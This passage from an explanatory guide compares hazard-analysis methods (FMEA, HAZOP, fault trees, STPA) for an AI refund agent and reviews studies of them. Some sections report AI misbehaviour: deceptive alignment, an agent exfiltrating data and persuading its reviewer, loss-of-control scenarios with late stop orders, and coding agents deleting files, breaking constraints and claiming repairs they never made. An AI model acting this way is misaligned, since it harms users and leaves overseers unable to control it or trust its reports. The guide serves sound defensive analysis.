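The last column is the risk priority number (RPN), which is severity × occurrence × detection and runs from 1 to 1,000. Teams have traditionally started with the failures that have the highest RPNs and worked down until they ran out of time or money.

The RPN resembles an expected loss, but it multiplies ranks instead of quantities. In the worksheet, a disclosure has about three times the severity rating of a duplicate refund, but it costs at least a hundred times as much ($20,000 against at most $200). Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, explains that multiplication needs a scale with equal steps and a true zero, which ranks don't have, and calls the result "nonsense squared". The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different RPNs. A hazardous fault and a flaw in a car's fit and finish, each affecting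 about one vehicle in three, can both have an RPN of 360. The hazardous fault scores no higher only because engineers have a moderately high chance of catching it during design.

*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) adds that the same small change in a rating can change the RPN by very different amounts. Raising the detection rating by one point adds 1 to the RPN when the other two ratings are both 1, and 100 when they are both 10.

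The risk priority number (RPN) underrates rare catastrophes most. Suppose the agent has permission to delete the shop's entire order database. The team rates a deletion 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 2 for detection, which gives an RPN of 20. Misspelling customers' names gets 2, 5 and 4, which gives 40, so the team would fix the spelling first. But if a deletion costs $2 million, happens once in 10 million requests and gets past the checks a fifth of the time, it costs an average of 4 cents per request. If a misspelling costs 50 cents in goodwill, happens once in 500 requests and gets past the checks two-fifths of the time, it costs an average of 0.04 cents per request, a hundredth as much as the deletion despite having twice the RPN.

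The 2019 handbook replaced the RPN with action priority. The team looks up its three ratings in a table and reads off High, Medium or Low. The table weights severity most, then occurrence, then detection. For a High priority, the team must either improve something or write down why the present controls are good enough. For a Medium, it should do the same, and a Low needs no action. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another FMEA standard for vehicles, also introduced this method.

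The change often does what its designers wanted. Barsalou gives the example of two failures, one rated 10, 6, 2 and the other 2, 6, 10. Both have an RPN of 120, but the first threatens somebody's life and customers would hardly notice the second. Action priority rates the first High and the second Low. Barsalou also generated 10,000 random sets of ratings. Action priority rated 3,199 of them High, and 249 of those had an RPN below 100, so a team that acted only on RPNs of 100 or more would have left them alone. The simulation made every rating equally common, which isn't true of real worksheets, so it compares the two rules but doesn't show how many dangerous faults the old one missed in practice.

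However, action priority rates both the database deletion and the misspelling Low. In the full table, which the software company Relyence reproduces in *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, an occurrence rating of 1 always gives Low, whatever the severity.

The disclosure in the worksheet starts as High because nobody checks the replies. If the shop then has a clerk read every reply and rates detection at 4, the disclosure's RPN falls to 80, the lowest of the four rows, and it becomes Low. At a detection rating of 5 or 6 it would be Medium, and at 7 still High. So the worst failure on the sheet may need no further action because of a guess about how well clerks spot a wrong address.

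A maker of brake parts may have years of records behind an occurrence rating of 1, but the shop has none for its agent. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025), a review of the method, describes the analysis of systems with no failure history as speculative. Older practice guarded against this by requiring attention to any severity of 9 or 10, regardless of the RPN (Quality Digest, 2020). The shop should keep that rule alongside the new table, for the same reason that severity should limit the agent's freedom when p is little better than a guess.

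Wheeler suggests rating each aspect from 1 to 5 and writing the ratings side by side as a three-digit code, with severity first. A deletion rated 5, 1, 1 becomes 511 and goes to the top of the list. But 511 also outranks 455, a failure almost as severe that happens constantly and that no check detects, so the code gives severity too much weight. Although Wheeler scorns the RPN, he thinks an FMEA can be worth doing before production, when there are no data yet, because it may turn up something the team has overlooked. The shop is at that stage, and it will benefit more from listing the failures than from scoring them.

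### Guide words and what-if questions

FMEA teams often find failure modes by brainstorming, so the list depends on who takes part. A HAZOP study replaces some of the brainstorming with guide words such as "more", "reverse" and "other than". According to Teikari, the team first defines what the system is meant to do and divides it into sections. It then pairs each guide word with properties such as flow or temperature, so that "more" with "flow" gives "increased flow". For each deviation, the team looks for causes and asks whether the existing safeguards are enough. A full study is likely to take several weeks.

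Software has no flow or temperature, so engineers have adapted the prompts. Teikari describes a Korean project on the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, where analysts used a checklist of 20 questions, such as what happens if a sensor reading is within its range but wrong. For a single hazard, a failure to order a shutdown, they had to apply the checklist to 19 software modules. They found that one module handled an out-of-range reading safely, but only after finishing all its other calculations, and they wanted that check to come first. A brainstorm would probably not have reached that level of detail.

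For the shop's payment software, whose job is to pay the approved amount once, promptly, to the customer's card, three guide words turn up the following:

- "No": the software pays nothing and returns no error. The agent tells the customer that the refund is on its way.
- "More": the software pays too much, or pays too many times. Two payments of $150 for the same kettle each pass the $200 limit.
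- "Late": the refund takes ten days. The customer has meanwhile complained to the card company and got the money back, so the shop pays twice.

Software studies often add "early" and "late" to the guide words because timing often matters in software. The late refund is the most useful of the three findings. It wasn't among the original five scenarios, and it can happen even when the agent decides correctly and the software pays the right amount to the right person.

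The structured what-if technique, or SWIFT, is quicker than a HAZOP but less detailed. A facilitator takes a whole step, such as "pay the refund", and asks questions that begin "what if" or "how could". A prepared list of headings keeps the discussion from settling on one type of failure. What if the payment company is down for an afternoon? What if a customer's message contains instructions aimed at the agent? What if two clerks open the same request? A small shop could cover the whole refund process this way in a morning. SWIFT does not work through every guide word as a HAZOP does, and it relies more on the facilitator.

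### Fault trees and shared causes

Each FMEA row covers one failure mode, and Barsalou lists as a weakness that the method doesn't consider failures that need several events together. A fault tree can represent these failures because it uses gates to join the causes of an unwanted event, called the top event. An OR gate requires only one of the events below it to happen, while an AND gate requires all of them.

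Teikari's example is a water tank with two pumps, either of which can supply enough water alone. The supply fails only if both pumps fail, which the fault tree shows as an AND gate. Each pump has four possible causes of failure, joined by an OR gate. This gives 16 pairs of causes that can cut off the water. Engineers call each pair a minimal cut set, the smallest group of events sufficient to cause the top event, which here is the loss of the water supply.

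Suppose the shop adds a program that checks each reply before the clerk reads it. A tree for the disclosure might look like this:

```
A customer's address reaches a stranger
└─ AND
   ├─ The draft reply contains the wrong address
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ The agent opens the wrong order             1 in 1,000
   │     └─ The database has merged two customers       1 in 10,000
   ├─ The checking program misses it                    1 in 10
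   └─ The clerk misses it                               1 in 5
```

For small probabilities, an OR gate approximately adds its inputs and an AND gate multiplies them. The chance of a disclosure is (0.001 + 0.0001) × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 1 in 45,000 requests. At $20,000 per disclosure, that costs an average of 44 cents a request. The shop gains $2.50 a request after paying for the clerk's review, so it still gains $2.06 after disclosure costs, ignoring the cost of the program.

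But multiplying assumes that the events are independent, and here they aren't, because the program and the clerk both compare the reply with the customer's record. If the database has merged two customers, the record contains the wrong address, so the reply matches it and passes both checks every time. The merged record should therefore bypass the AND gate and lead straight to the top event. The chance of a disclosure becomes 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.0001, or about 1 in 8,300. The expected loss rises to $2.40 a request, which leaves the shop only 10 cents ahead. Merged records cause one in eleven of the bad drafts but five in six of the disclosures. Repairing the database would prevent those disclosures, but another check against the same record would catch none of them.

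Checkers that are built alike can also fail for the same reason. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents based on the same model tended strongly to fail together, and they warn against multiplying reliabilities without evidence that the failures are independent. If the shop's checking program runs on the same model as its agent, the 1 in 10 is probably too optimistic even when the agent has simply opened the wrong order.

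Teikari leaves probabilities out of fault trees for ordinary software, reasoning that software is deterministic and either correct or incorrect. That reasoning is weaker for a language model, which has a failure rate because it can handle the same request correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Even without probabilities, the corrected tree is useful because it shows that the merged record is enough on its own to cause a disclosure.

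The methods also work in sequence. The Korean reactor project took its list of software-related hazards from an FMEA, used HAZOP to find the weak areas of the design, and then drew fault trees to trace the exact error in each.

### Versions for machine learning and AI agents

Researchers have adapted FMEA both to the process of building a model and to the finished system. In *Introducing The ML FMEA* (2025), Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, most of whom work at the autonomous-vehicle developer Torc Robotics, apply it to the building process. They treat building a machine-learning model as a production line with eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after launch, and provide a worksheet with failure modes, causes and remedies already filled in. For instance, if data collection runs late, the model may learn from the wrong season. Test data derived from the training data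 give false reassurance, and a team that can't return to an earlier version may be stuck with a faulty one.

The pre-filled rows are a convenient checklist, but some of the remedies only loosely fit the failures they are paired with. The remedy for choosing the wrong algorithm is to tune the settings of the chosen one, and the remedy for badly constructed input variables is to keep good records of how the team constructed them. The worksheet also still uses the RPN, six years after the car industry's handbook dropped it. The shop couldn't carry out most of the eleven steps, because it would buy a model rather than train one. The last few do apply, including testing on independent cases, keeping the old version available and watching for a decline in performance.

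Pan and colleagues take the second approach. Their AI-FMEA sorts failures into four levels: components, the agent's working loop, its conduct, and networks of agents together with their governance. A summary table lists twelve failure modes, each with typical causes, warning signs and controls. Several have no close counterpart in a worksheet for a machine:

- Data shift, where the cases change after testing. The shop starts selling furniture, and customers ask about collection fees that the test requests never mentioned.
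- Miscalibration, where the agent's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. If it is right 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, a rule that sends only low-confidence requests to a clerk will send too few.
- Tool errors, such as a payment service that switches from dollars to cents without warning.

Pan and colleagues also mention unclear escalation paths, which they treat as an organisational condition that affects whether people notice and contain a technical failure. For example, the agent may correctly pass a request to a person, but do so over a weekend when nobody is responsible for the queue.

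The table in the AI-FMEA lists candidate entries for a worksheet but has no ratings for severity, occurrence or detection, so users have to assess these themselves. Occurrence would be particularly hard to rate. Pan and colleagues note that reports of AI incidents rarely record how much a system was used, and they accept such reports as evidence about causes but not about rates.

Neither paper gives evidence that its adaptation works better than an ordinary FMEA or a good brainstorm. Schmitt and colleagues leave a proof of concept to future work. Pan and colleagues present three case studies, on road tests of self-driving cars, an image classifier under attack and simulated errors in a vehicle's perception, but these illustrate statistical methods and don't apply the AI-FMEA. Both papers show that plausible AI failures can be described in the FMEA format, but neither tests whether teams that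 use the format find more failures or have fewer after launch.

The format can also make a row look more informative than it is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives a sample entry in which the component is a model's alignment training and the failure mode is "Deceptive alignment occurs", because the training rewarded outputs that fool human reviewers. The entry lists severity as catastrophic and occurrence as "low but non-zero", and gives the resulting criticality as extreme. That may well be right, but it rests almost entirely on the severity rating. A team that rounded "low but non-zero" down to an occurrence rating of 1 would get an action priority of Low.

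CSIRO recommends FMEA for finding both ethical and technical failures in AI systems, but notes that the method can't detect complex failures of the whole system. Pan and colleagues describe such a failure, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No component appears to have failed by itself, so a team checking the parts one at a time could rate each as sound.

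## Listing failures in the way a system is controlled

In Leveson and Thomas's account, NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander even though its legs, sensors and software each did what their designers expected. Sensors in the legs had to report touchdown so that the software could shut off the descent engines at once. The legs normally produced false signals as they unfolded, but nobody had written this into the software's requirements. The programmers had also set the software to start early, to even out the load on the processor. As a result, the software treated the false signals as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

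Safeguards can contribute to accidents too. Some aircraft have software that stops pilots from reversing the engines' thrust in flight. When an airliner landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012, the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not register the landing, so the software kept the reversers shut. The pilots assumed the reversers had opened as usual, so they raised the engine power. The plane sped up and hit a highway embankment.

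STPA deals with such accidents by treating safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a whole department, gives commands to a process and gets feedback from it. It chooses commands using a rule and its current picture of the process, which Leveson and Thomas call the process model. The pilots in Moscow had the wrong picture, so they gave a command that would have been right if the reversers had opened. A harmful command can still come from a broken part, but it can also come from missing feedback, a bad rule or two controllers working against each other. The analysis has four steps.

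### Losses, hazards and the control diagram

The team begins by naming the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the shop, the losses might be money and customers' privacy, and the hazards might be these:

- The shop pays a refund that it does not owe.
- The shop still owes a refund 14 days after the customer returned the goods.
- A customer's personal details reach somebody else.

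Each hazard describes the shop as a whole. "The agent opens the wrong order" doesn't belong on the list because it is only one cause of the third hazard, and a team that started from it might overlook the merged customer records. Leveson and Thomas suggest no more than seven to ten hazards. The team then reverses each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the shop must pay every refund it owes within 14 days". A further constraint covers what the shop must do if the hazard arises anyway, such as noticing a wrong payment and asking for the money back.

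In the second step, the team draws a diagram of who controls what. Suppose the shop has a supervisor who approves refunds above $100. In the diagram, ↓ marks a command and ↑ marks feedback.

```
Manager
   ↓ returns policy, approval threshold, agent on or off
   ↑ weekly sample of cases, complaints
Supervisor
   ↓ approve or refuse a refund above $100
   ↑ the agent's summary of the request
Refund agent
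   ↓ pay refund
   ↑ "payment accepted"
Payment software
   ↓ transfer money
   ↑ transfer completed or returned
Customer's card account
   (the card company can also return money here after a
    dispute; it notifies only the shop's bookkeeper)
```

Drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a flaw. Leveson and Thomas mention controllers that lack the feedback they need, and pairs of controllers that can give conflicting commands without detecting the conflict. The shop has both problems. The supervisor decides based only on the agent's summary. The agent and the card company can each refund the customer, and neither the agent nor the supervisor is notified of disputes.

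An arrow means only that somebody can send a command or a report. The later steps cover whether it arrives and whether anyone obeys it.

### Finding unsafe commands

In the third step, the team checks each command for four types of circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. The table applies these types to the agent's command to pay a refund and to the supervisor's approval.

| Type | Agent: "pay refund" | Supervisor: "approve refund" |
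|---|---|---|
| Not given | The customer has returned the kettle and the agent does not pay | A valid request waits in the queue and nobody approves it |
| Given wrongly | The agent pays for goods the customer has kept, or pays $90 for a $40 kettle | The supervisor approves a refund on the wrong order |
| Wrong time or order | The agent pays before the warehouse has checked the parcel | The supervisor approves after the card company has already returned the money |
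| Stopped too soon or applied too long | During a product recall, the agent stops paying before every buyer has a refund, or goes on to refund buyers of the safe replacement | A blanket approval for the recall stays in force after the recall ends |

The last type applies only to commands that continue over time. A single refund is over as soon as the agent orders it, so the team would write "not applicable" in that row for ordinary requests. The type does apply to the recall, because the agent keeps paying until someone tells it to stop.

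Every entry has to include the circumstances, since paying refunds is usually right. The circumstances should be facts about the situation, not someone's beliefs about it. "The supervisor approves after the card company has returned the money" is a proper entry. The supervisor's belief that the shop still owes the money helps explain the mistake, so it belongs in the next step. The team keeps an entry even when a safeguard exists, because STPA covers the worst case, in which the safeguard may not work.

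Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as "provably complete", meaning that every unsafe command will fit under one of them. A team filling in the table can still forget that the warehouse has to check the parcel.

STPA's main addition to the earlier arithmetic is the right-hand column, which covers the reviewer as a second controller. A reviewer can cause a loss by approving the agent's correct decision too late, whereas the break-even formula counts only the agent's failures that the reviewer misses.

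### From loss scenarios to design constraints

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe command could arise. Suppose a customer returns a $150 coffee machine in the week after Christmas. The agent correctly works out that the shop owes her the money and sends the supervisor a summary, which joins a long queue. On the eighth day the customer complains to her card company, which returns the $150 and notifies the bookkeeper. On the ninth day the supervisor reads the summary, which was accurate when the agent wrote it, and approves the refund. The agent then pays the customer a second time, even though the agent, the supervisor and the payment software have all followed their instructions.

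The guide word "late" had already revealed a double refund caused by slow payment software. STPA shows that a double refund could also happen through the approval queue, even with faster software.

Leveson and Thomas warn against listing single causes, such as "dispute notice delayed", because the danger often comes from several causes combined. They also want scenarios in which the command was right but something went wrong afterwards. For example, the bank might return a transfer because the customer has closed her account. The agent has seen only "payment accepted" and has already told her the money is on its way. To cover security, the team also asks how somebody could cause the same scenario on purpose. A dishonest customer could open a dispute while her request was still in the queue.

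The shop can turn two of these findings into design constraints.

1. *The shop must not pay a refund without checking, at the moment of payment, that the customer has not already had the money back.* This deals with the late approval. It leaves open whether the payment software looks up disputes itself or the bookkeeper flags them, and Leveson and Thomas recommend leaving such choices open at this stage. The shop can test the constraint before launch by opening a dummy dispute while a request is waiting.
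2. *The supervisor must see the customer's message and the order record before approving.* This deals with the uninformed approval. If the agent has opened the wrong order, it may write a perfectly accurate summary of the wrong order. A supervisor who sees nothing else has nothing to compare it with, and her catch rate (d) for this failure will be close to zero however careful she is. With the message in front of her, she can notice that the names don't match.

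The second constraint also affects whether the check is worth doing. With d near zero, even a very quick check would be wasted on this failure. Showing her two more documents may take a few seconds per case and could make the check worthwhile.

### What analysts have found in AI systems

Some hazards that STPA identifies in AI systems have little to do with the model. Crombie and Byrne (2023), in *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*, studied a language-processing tool at The Aerospace Corporation, where they work. The tool reads managers' weekly reports and flags risks that may affect several customers. One hazard they listed was that managers would leave bad news out of the reports, in which case even a perfect language model would miss it. To address this, they proposed guidance telling managers to report problems.

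They drew 13 control structures for this one tool, wrote 155 loss scenarios and proposed over 100 mitigations. These totals are weak evidence of how useful the analysis was. They produced 39 of the scenarios by writing three for each control structure, so a different template would have given a different number. They don't report comparing the scenarios with anything that later went wrong with the tool.

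In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) made an early attempt to adapt STPA to machine learning. They analysed a hospital warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin doser and the use of image generators for storyboards. In the hospital case, they found that the order of the control diagram depended on a management decision. If doctors may ignore an alarm, they control the use of the system, but if the hospital makes them act on every alarm, the system partly controls them. The researchers concluded that STPA needed few changes and wrote a step-by-step guideline called PHASE for people with no training in system safety.

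Rismani and colleagues checked their findings against published research and with experts, and four graduate students tried out a draft of the guideline. These are reasonable checks on whether the scenarios are plausible and the instructions are clear. Nobody compared the findings with later failures, and none of the three systems was the kind of agent the shop wants.

More recent work does look at agents. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines an imaginary AI company that uses a capable but possibly untrustworthy agent for its own research. The analysis follows one of 18 hazards, that the agent sends confidential data outside the company. In one scenario, staff notice an attempt but delay shutting the agent down because the research is urgent. In another, the agent persuades a human reviewer that its work is harmless. The setup came from an earlier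 outline of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Mylius found several causes that the outline had not spelled out, but the outline was never meant to be exhaustive, so this was an easy test. Because the company is imaginary, there is no later record to check the analysis against.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem of a late command as the shop's coffee machine, with much more at stake. The paper uses public documents to reconstruct a typical AI developer whose coding agent can change the company's own software. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably limit, check, undo or stop such changes in time to prevent serious harm. One of the unsafe commands it lists is an order to stop the agent that comes after the agent has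 already produced something harmful. The order may be late because the person in charge recognised the danger but had to wait for a decision procedure, or because the warning was stuck in a queue.

Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods, one of which was to search the published rules for gaps. They found a named role with the power to extend a model's use but none with the power to restrict it, though they acknowledge that companies may not have published this. The shop should ask the same question about its manager's off switch, particularly for a Saturday night. They used the other method to examine how sound safeguards weaken in everyday use. For instance, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation together with its code is inclined to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. This is another reason to show the shop's supervisor more than the agent's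 summary. Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of these problems occurs in practice.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of prompts for the fourth step, covering the simple case of a person controlling a process that contains an AI system. The problems it lists include a system that acts faster than the person can respond, an organisation that depends on the system too much to switch it off, a person who overestimates what the system can do, and managers who relax the rules after a quiet period that was only luck. Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an invented intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They found the table easy to apply, but they had written both it and the example, and they did not compare it with another method.

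The agreement among these papers on slow human responses is weaker support than it looks, because the 2025 and 2026 papers on loss of control share an author and both thank Mylius for advice. None of the five analyses was checked against later events. The closest to such a check is a pilot at Google, which Mylius reports second-hand. Two engineers working part-time for five months applied STPA to the reliability of an online service. They found defects and concluded that doing the analysis first "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is encouraging, but the engineers judged this with hindsight, the system was not an AI agent, and a co-author of the STPA handbook helped write the account. For AI, the published work shows that analysts can produce plausible scenarios with STPA, but not what share of real failures they would have foreseen.

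### Probabilities, wrong diagrams and too many scenarios

STPA gives no probabilities, so the shop can't use it alone to decide whether a $1.50 check is worth paying for. Leveson and Thomas reply that nobody can know the likelihood of a software hazard before the detailed design exists, and often not even afterwards. They say real projects have often dismissed reasonable scenarios as extremely unlikely. Mylius adds that expert judgement may be the best guide where data are scarce and the possible harm is severe.

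The reply is convincing for rare, severe failures, where p would be a guess anyway, but less so for common, cheap ones. The shop can count double refunds during its first few weeks and use the break-even formula to decide how much to spend on preventing them. It can rank disclosure scenarios by severity, which STPA makes easy because the team links every unsafe command to a hazard and every hazard to a loss.

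Critics can also object that the analysis depends on a correct control diagram. Leveson and Thomas say that mistakes about who controls whom usually matter little. A team that draws a command as feedback will still consider what happens when that message is late or missing, but one step later. The analysis is less likely to catch something the team has left out altogether. If the shop had forgotten the card company, the prompts in step four about conflicting commands could have revealed the omission, but only if somebody in the room knew about card disputes. The bookkeeper should therefore see the diagram before the team relies on it.

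Even well-informed teams will draw different diagrams. Carlucci and colleagues accept this but argue that the method at least leaves the analysts' judgements open to inspection. Rismani and colleagues point to a deeper limit, because commands and feedback are a poor description of people who decide things together or influence each other informally. Sometimes a team may be unable to draw any arrangement that would keep the system under control. Barrett and colleagues suggest that this finding can be useful, because the designers then know not to build the system.

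The number of scenarios is the most practical difficulty. Carlucci and colleagues started with a simple diagram of three controllers and seven commands. They identified 22 unsafe commands and then, with a language model helping to draft them, about 250 loss scenarios. They found these too detailed to work with and condensed them into roughly 30 general types. Condensing makes the list readable but removes details a designer needs. For example, a shop that read only "procedural delay", one of the general types, would not learn that it has to check for card disputes at the moment of payment.

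Mylius proposes narrowing the analysis earlier. The team still draws the whole control structure, but at the third step it keeps only the unsafe commands that could lead to the loss it cares about most, and writes scenarios only for those. Mylius advises AI companies to begin with a pilot in which one or two people study a single threat. They get the details of the system from people who know it well, compare their list with the risks the company had already identified, and record how long the work took. Someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks.

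The shop could start with a pilot covering address disclosures and the agent's command to send a reply. If the shop finds nothing that the FMEA worksheet missed, it has lost little and has a reason not to extend the pilot to the other commands.

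## How complete, repeatable and costly the lists are

If the shop runs both an FMEA and an STPA pilot on its refund agent, it will get two lists that only partly agree. Researchers have compared such lists, mostly in hospitals and on vehicle software. They have also checked some of them against incidents and recorded how long they took to make.

### Different methods on the same system

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 engineering students into three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, each on a different system. The three systems were a train door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-warning system. After two hours of training on a technique, the group had two hours to write safety requirements for the software. The table gives the averages over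 the three systems.

| Technique | Share of requirements | Share of requirement types | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 |

STPA did best even allowing for the extra time, producing about a third more requirements than FMEA in about a quarter more time. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column recall, which normally means the share of everything there is to find. But the three figures add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of what the groups wrote, counting a requirement twice if two groups found it. They don't show that STPA finds 44% of the dangers in a system. The students had little experience of safety analysis and produced only nine reports in total. One of the two schemes for sorting requirements into types also came from Leveson, who devised STPA. The experiment is fair evidence that beginners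 write more requirements with STPA, but weaker evidence that they miss fewer dangers.

A comparison on car software found less difference. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, studied a system that warns of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. They wanted an outside test because many of the earlier comparisons in STPA's favour came from people who had helped develop it. One researcher on the team had already analysed the system with STPA, and another did an FMEA from the same documents without having looked at those results. The two analyses took about the same time and gave similar results. But each method had only one analyst, so a difference in skill could have hidden or created a difference between the methods.

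In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) used groups instead of single analysts. They ran two workshops on one day at a service that monitors patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Five staff spent two hours using SWIFT, the quick what-if method, and five others with the same mix of jobs spent six hours using a healthcare version of FMEA. Both groups had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of the service.

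The SWIFT group listed 61 risks and the FMEA group 72. Seventeen of the SWIFT risks fully matched a risk on the FMEA list, 11 partly matched and 33 had no match. The groups also disagreed about which risks were serious. The FMEA group gave 12 risks its highest rating and wanted to analyse them further, but none of these fully matched a risk on the SWIFT list. SWIFT produced far more risks per hour, but the FMEA group also had to rate its risks and decide which to pursue.

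### Different teams with the same method

Different teams using the same method produce different lists. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared two hospital teams that had separately carried out an FMEA on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams divided the process into much the same steps, and each listed 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists. Their severity ratings and risk priority numbers also differed so much that the teams would have worked on different problems first.

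So each team had found about a third of what the other found. In the warfarin clinic, where both the people and the method differed, the figure was also about a third, counting partial matches as half. The comparison is rough because the studies used different matching rules, but it suggests that much of the apparent disagreement between methods comes from differences between the people using them. The shop would probably gain more from a second group of people than from a long debate about which method to use.

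Members of one team can also disagree widely about ratings. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021), seven staff at a cancer centre separately rated 34 possible failures in lung radiotherapy. For half the failures, scores for severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than five points on a ten-point scale. The team settled the differences in a two-hour meeting.

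A difference of three points could matter to the shop, because its worksheet gave the address disclosure a Low priority with a detection rating of 4 and a High priority with a 7. If the manager says 4 and the clerk says 7, the shop should find out why before it agrees on a number. The clerk may know that customers often write from an address that isn't on their account, which makes a wrong address hard to spot.

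### Estimating what both lists missed

When two teams work independently and produce different lists, the overlap between the lists gives an estimate of how many failures neither team found. Ecologists estimate wild animal populations the same way. They catch, mark and release some animals, then check how many in the next catch are already marked.

Suppose one team at the shop lists 30 failures, another lists 24, and 12 are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 24, or half. If it found half of all failures, its 30 must be half of a total of 60. In general,

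estimated total = (length of list 1 × length of list 2) ÷ number on both lists

which here is 30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60. The two lists contain 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different failures, so 18 are on neither.

The hospital lists look less complete. Two lists of 50 with 17 in common imply a total of about 147, and the teams had listed 83 of these. For the warfarin clinic, Potts and colleagues used a version of the formula adjusted for small samples and estimated that there were 190 risks, of which the workshops had found about 110.

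These totals depend on what counts as the same failure. Two of the researchers first matched the clinic's lists separately and agreed only moderately, so they introduced partial matches. The estimate of 190 would fall to about 150 if every partial match counted as a full one, and rise to about 258 if none counted.

Shared blind spots cause a more serious error by making the estimate too low. Suppose the shop's agent could fail in 80 ways, but 20 of them involve card disputes and bank rules that nobody on either team understands. The teams would still produce lists of 30 and 24 with 12 in common, and the formula would still give 60. They would estimate that 18 failures were unlisted when there were actually 38, and they couldn't detect the other 20 from their lists.

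Obvious failures have a similar effect. Suppose 6 of the 12 shared entries, such as paying the wrong amount, are so obvious that any team would write them down. Finding those 6 doesn't show how good the teams are at finding the rest. Without them the lists have 24 and 18 entries with 6 in common, which gives an estimate of 72, and adding the 6 back makes 78. The estimate will instead be too high if one team concentrates on payments and the other on replies, because they will share few entries even if each is thorough.

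Earlier investigations at the warfarin clinic had found serious problems in communication with family doctors and other services. Both workshops largely missed these because they worked from a diagram that covered only what the clinic itself controlled. Neither mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinic takes blood samples. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but left this off the final list because it didn't fit the structure of the analysis. Potts and colleagues advise teams to write down such points and review them later instead of ruling them out.

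The shop could therefore give its two teams different diagrams as well as different members. It should treat the resulting estimate as a warning about how many failures remain unknown. The estimate doesn't measure their severity, which nobody can rate until someone describes the failures. But the $200 payment limit restricts wrong payments even when their causes are on neither list, and an agent without permission to delete the order database can't delete it for an unforeseen reason. A higher estimate of missing failures strengthens the case for such limits.

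### Comparing the lists with real incidents

Shebl and colleagues also checked the antibiotic lists against three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported kind of incident. Neither team had thought of omitted doses, even though they happened regularly on the wards and the teams' combined list had 83 failures.

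The radiotherapy list did slightly better. It had 36 entries after the team's meeting and covered 25 of the 38 incidents that staff had reported over two years. Of the 13 it missed, six were delays and three were problems with appointment times. In two others, staff failed to take a weekly image. The remaining two were a failure to tell a patient that the purpose of treatment had changed and a technical fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable.

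Together the two studies cover 60 incidents, and the lists had missed 22 of them. In 18 of those 22, something happened late, at the wrong time or not at all. Perhaps people asked to imagine failures think first of wrong actions. The first five failures that came to mind for the refund agent were all wrong actions too, and none was a refund that the shop owed but never paid. The HAZOP guide words "no" and "late" and the STPA categories "not given" and "wrong time or order" prompt a team to consider missing and mistimed actions. That is a good reason for the shop to use them, although neither hospital study tested whether they would have helped.

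Incident databases are a poor standard for judging a list. Staff report only some of what goes wrong, and Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which a hospital's reporting system picked up about 6% of the harmful events that a systematic search of patient records found. At that rate, 22 reports would represent more than 350 events, and the unreported ones might be quite different in kind. A listed failure with no matching report isn't necessarily a false alarm, because it may be rare or staff may already be preventing it.

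The reports also contain little evidence about severe failures. All the antibiotic incidents that matched the teams' lists had caused no harm or minor harm. In radiotherapy, 34 of the 38 were near misses or breaches of procedure, and the other four were minor. A severity-first rule depends on teams anticipating rare, severe problems, but the hospital studies measure how well they anticipate common, mild ones.

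The test was easy in one respect, because the antibiotic incidents had happened in the teams' own hospitals during the three years before they met. The radiotherapy team was also analysing a service it already ran. A shop that has never used an AI agent has no such experience, so its first list will probably be less complete. But a refund process has fewer steps and people than a hospital ward, and software can log every action the agent takes. The accounts will show a double refund, but some failures will still escape the records. For example, a stranger who receives somebody else's address may delete the message without reporting it.

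For AI agents, there is much less evidence to compare a list with. The report *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* noted in August 2025 that there was still little data on how agents fail in real use. More data has since become available on agents that write software. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) compares the risks discussed in research papers with the failures that users of coding agents met in practice. The papers gave more attention to matters such as copyright. In practice, the most common problem was agents breaking constraints (40% of failures), followed by destructive operations such as deleting working files (about 25%). Some agents also claimed to have made repairs they had never made. A shop that built its list only from published research might overlook the risk that an agent tells a customer it has paid a refund when it hasn't.

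### What the lists cost and why teams skip them

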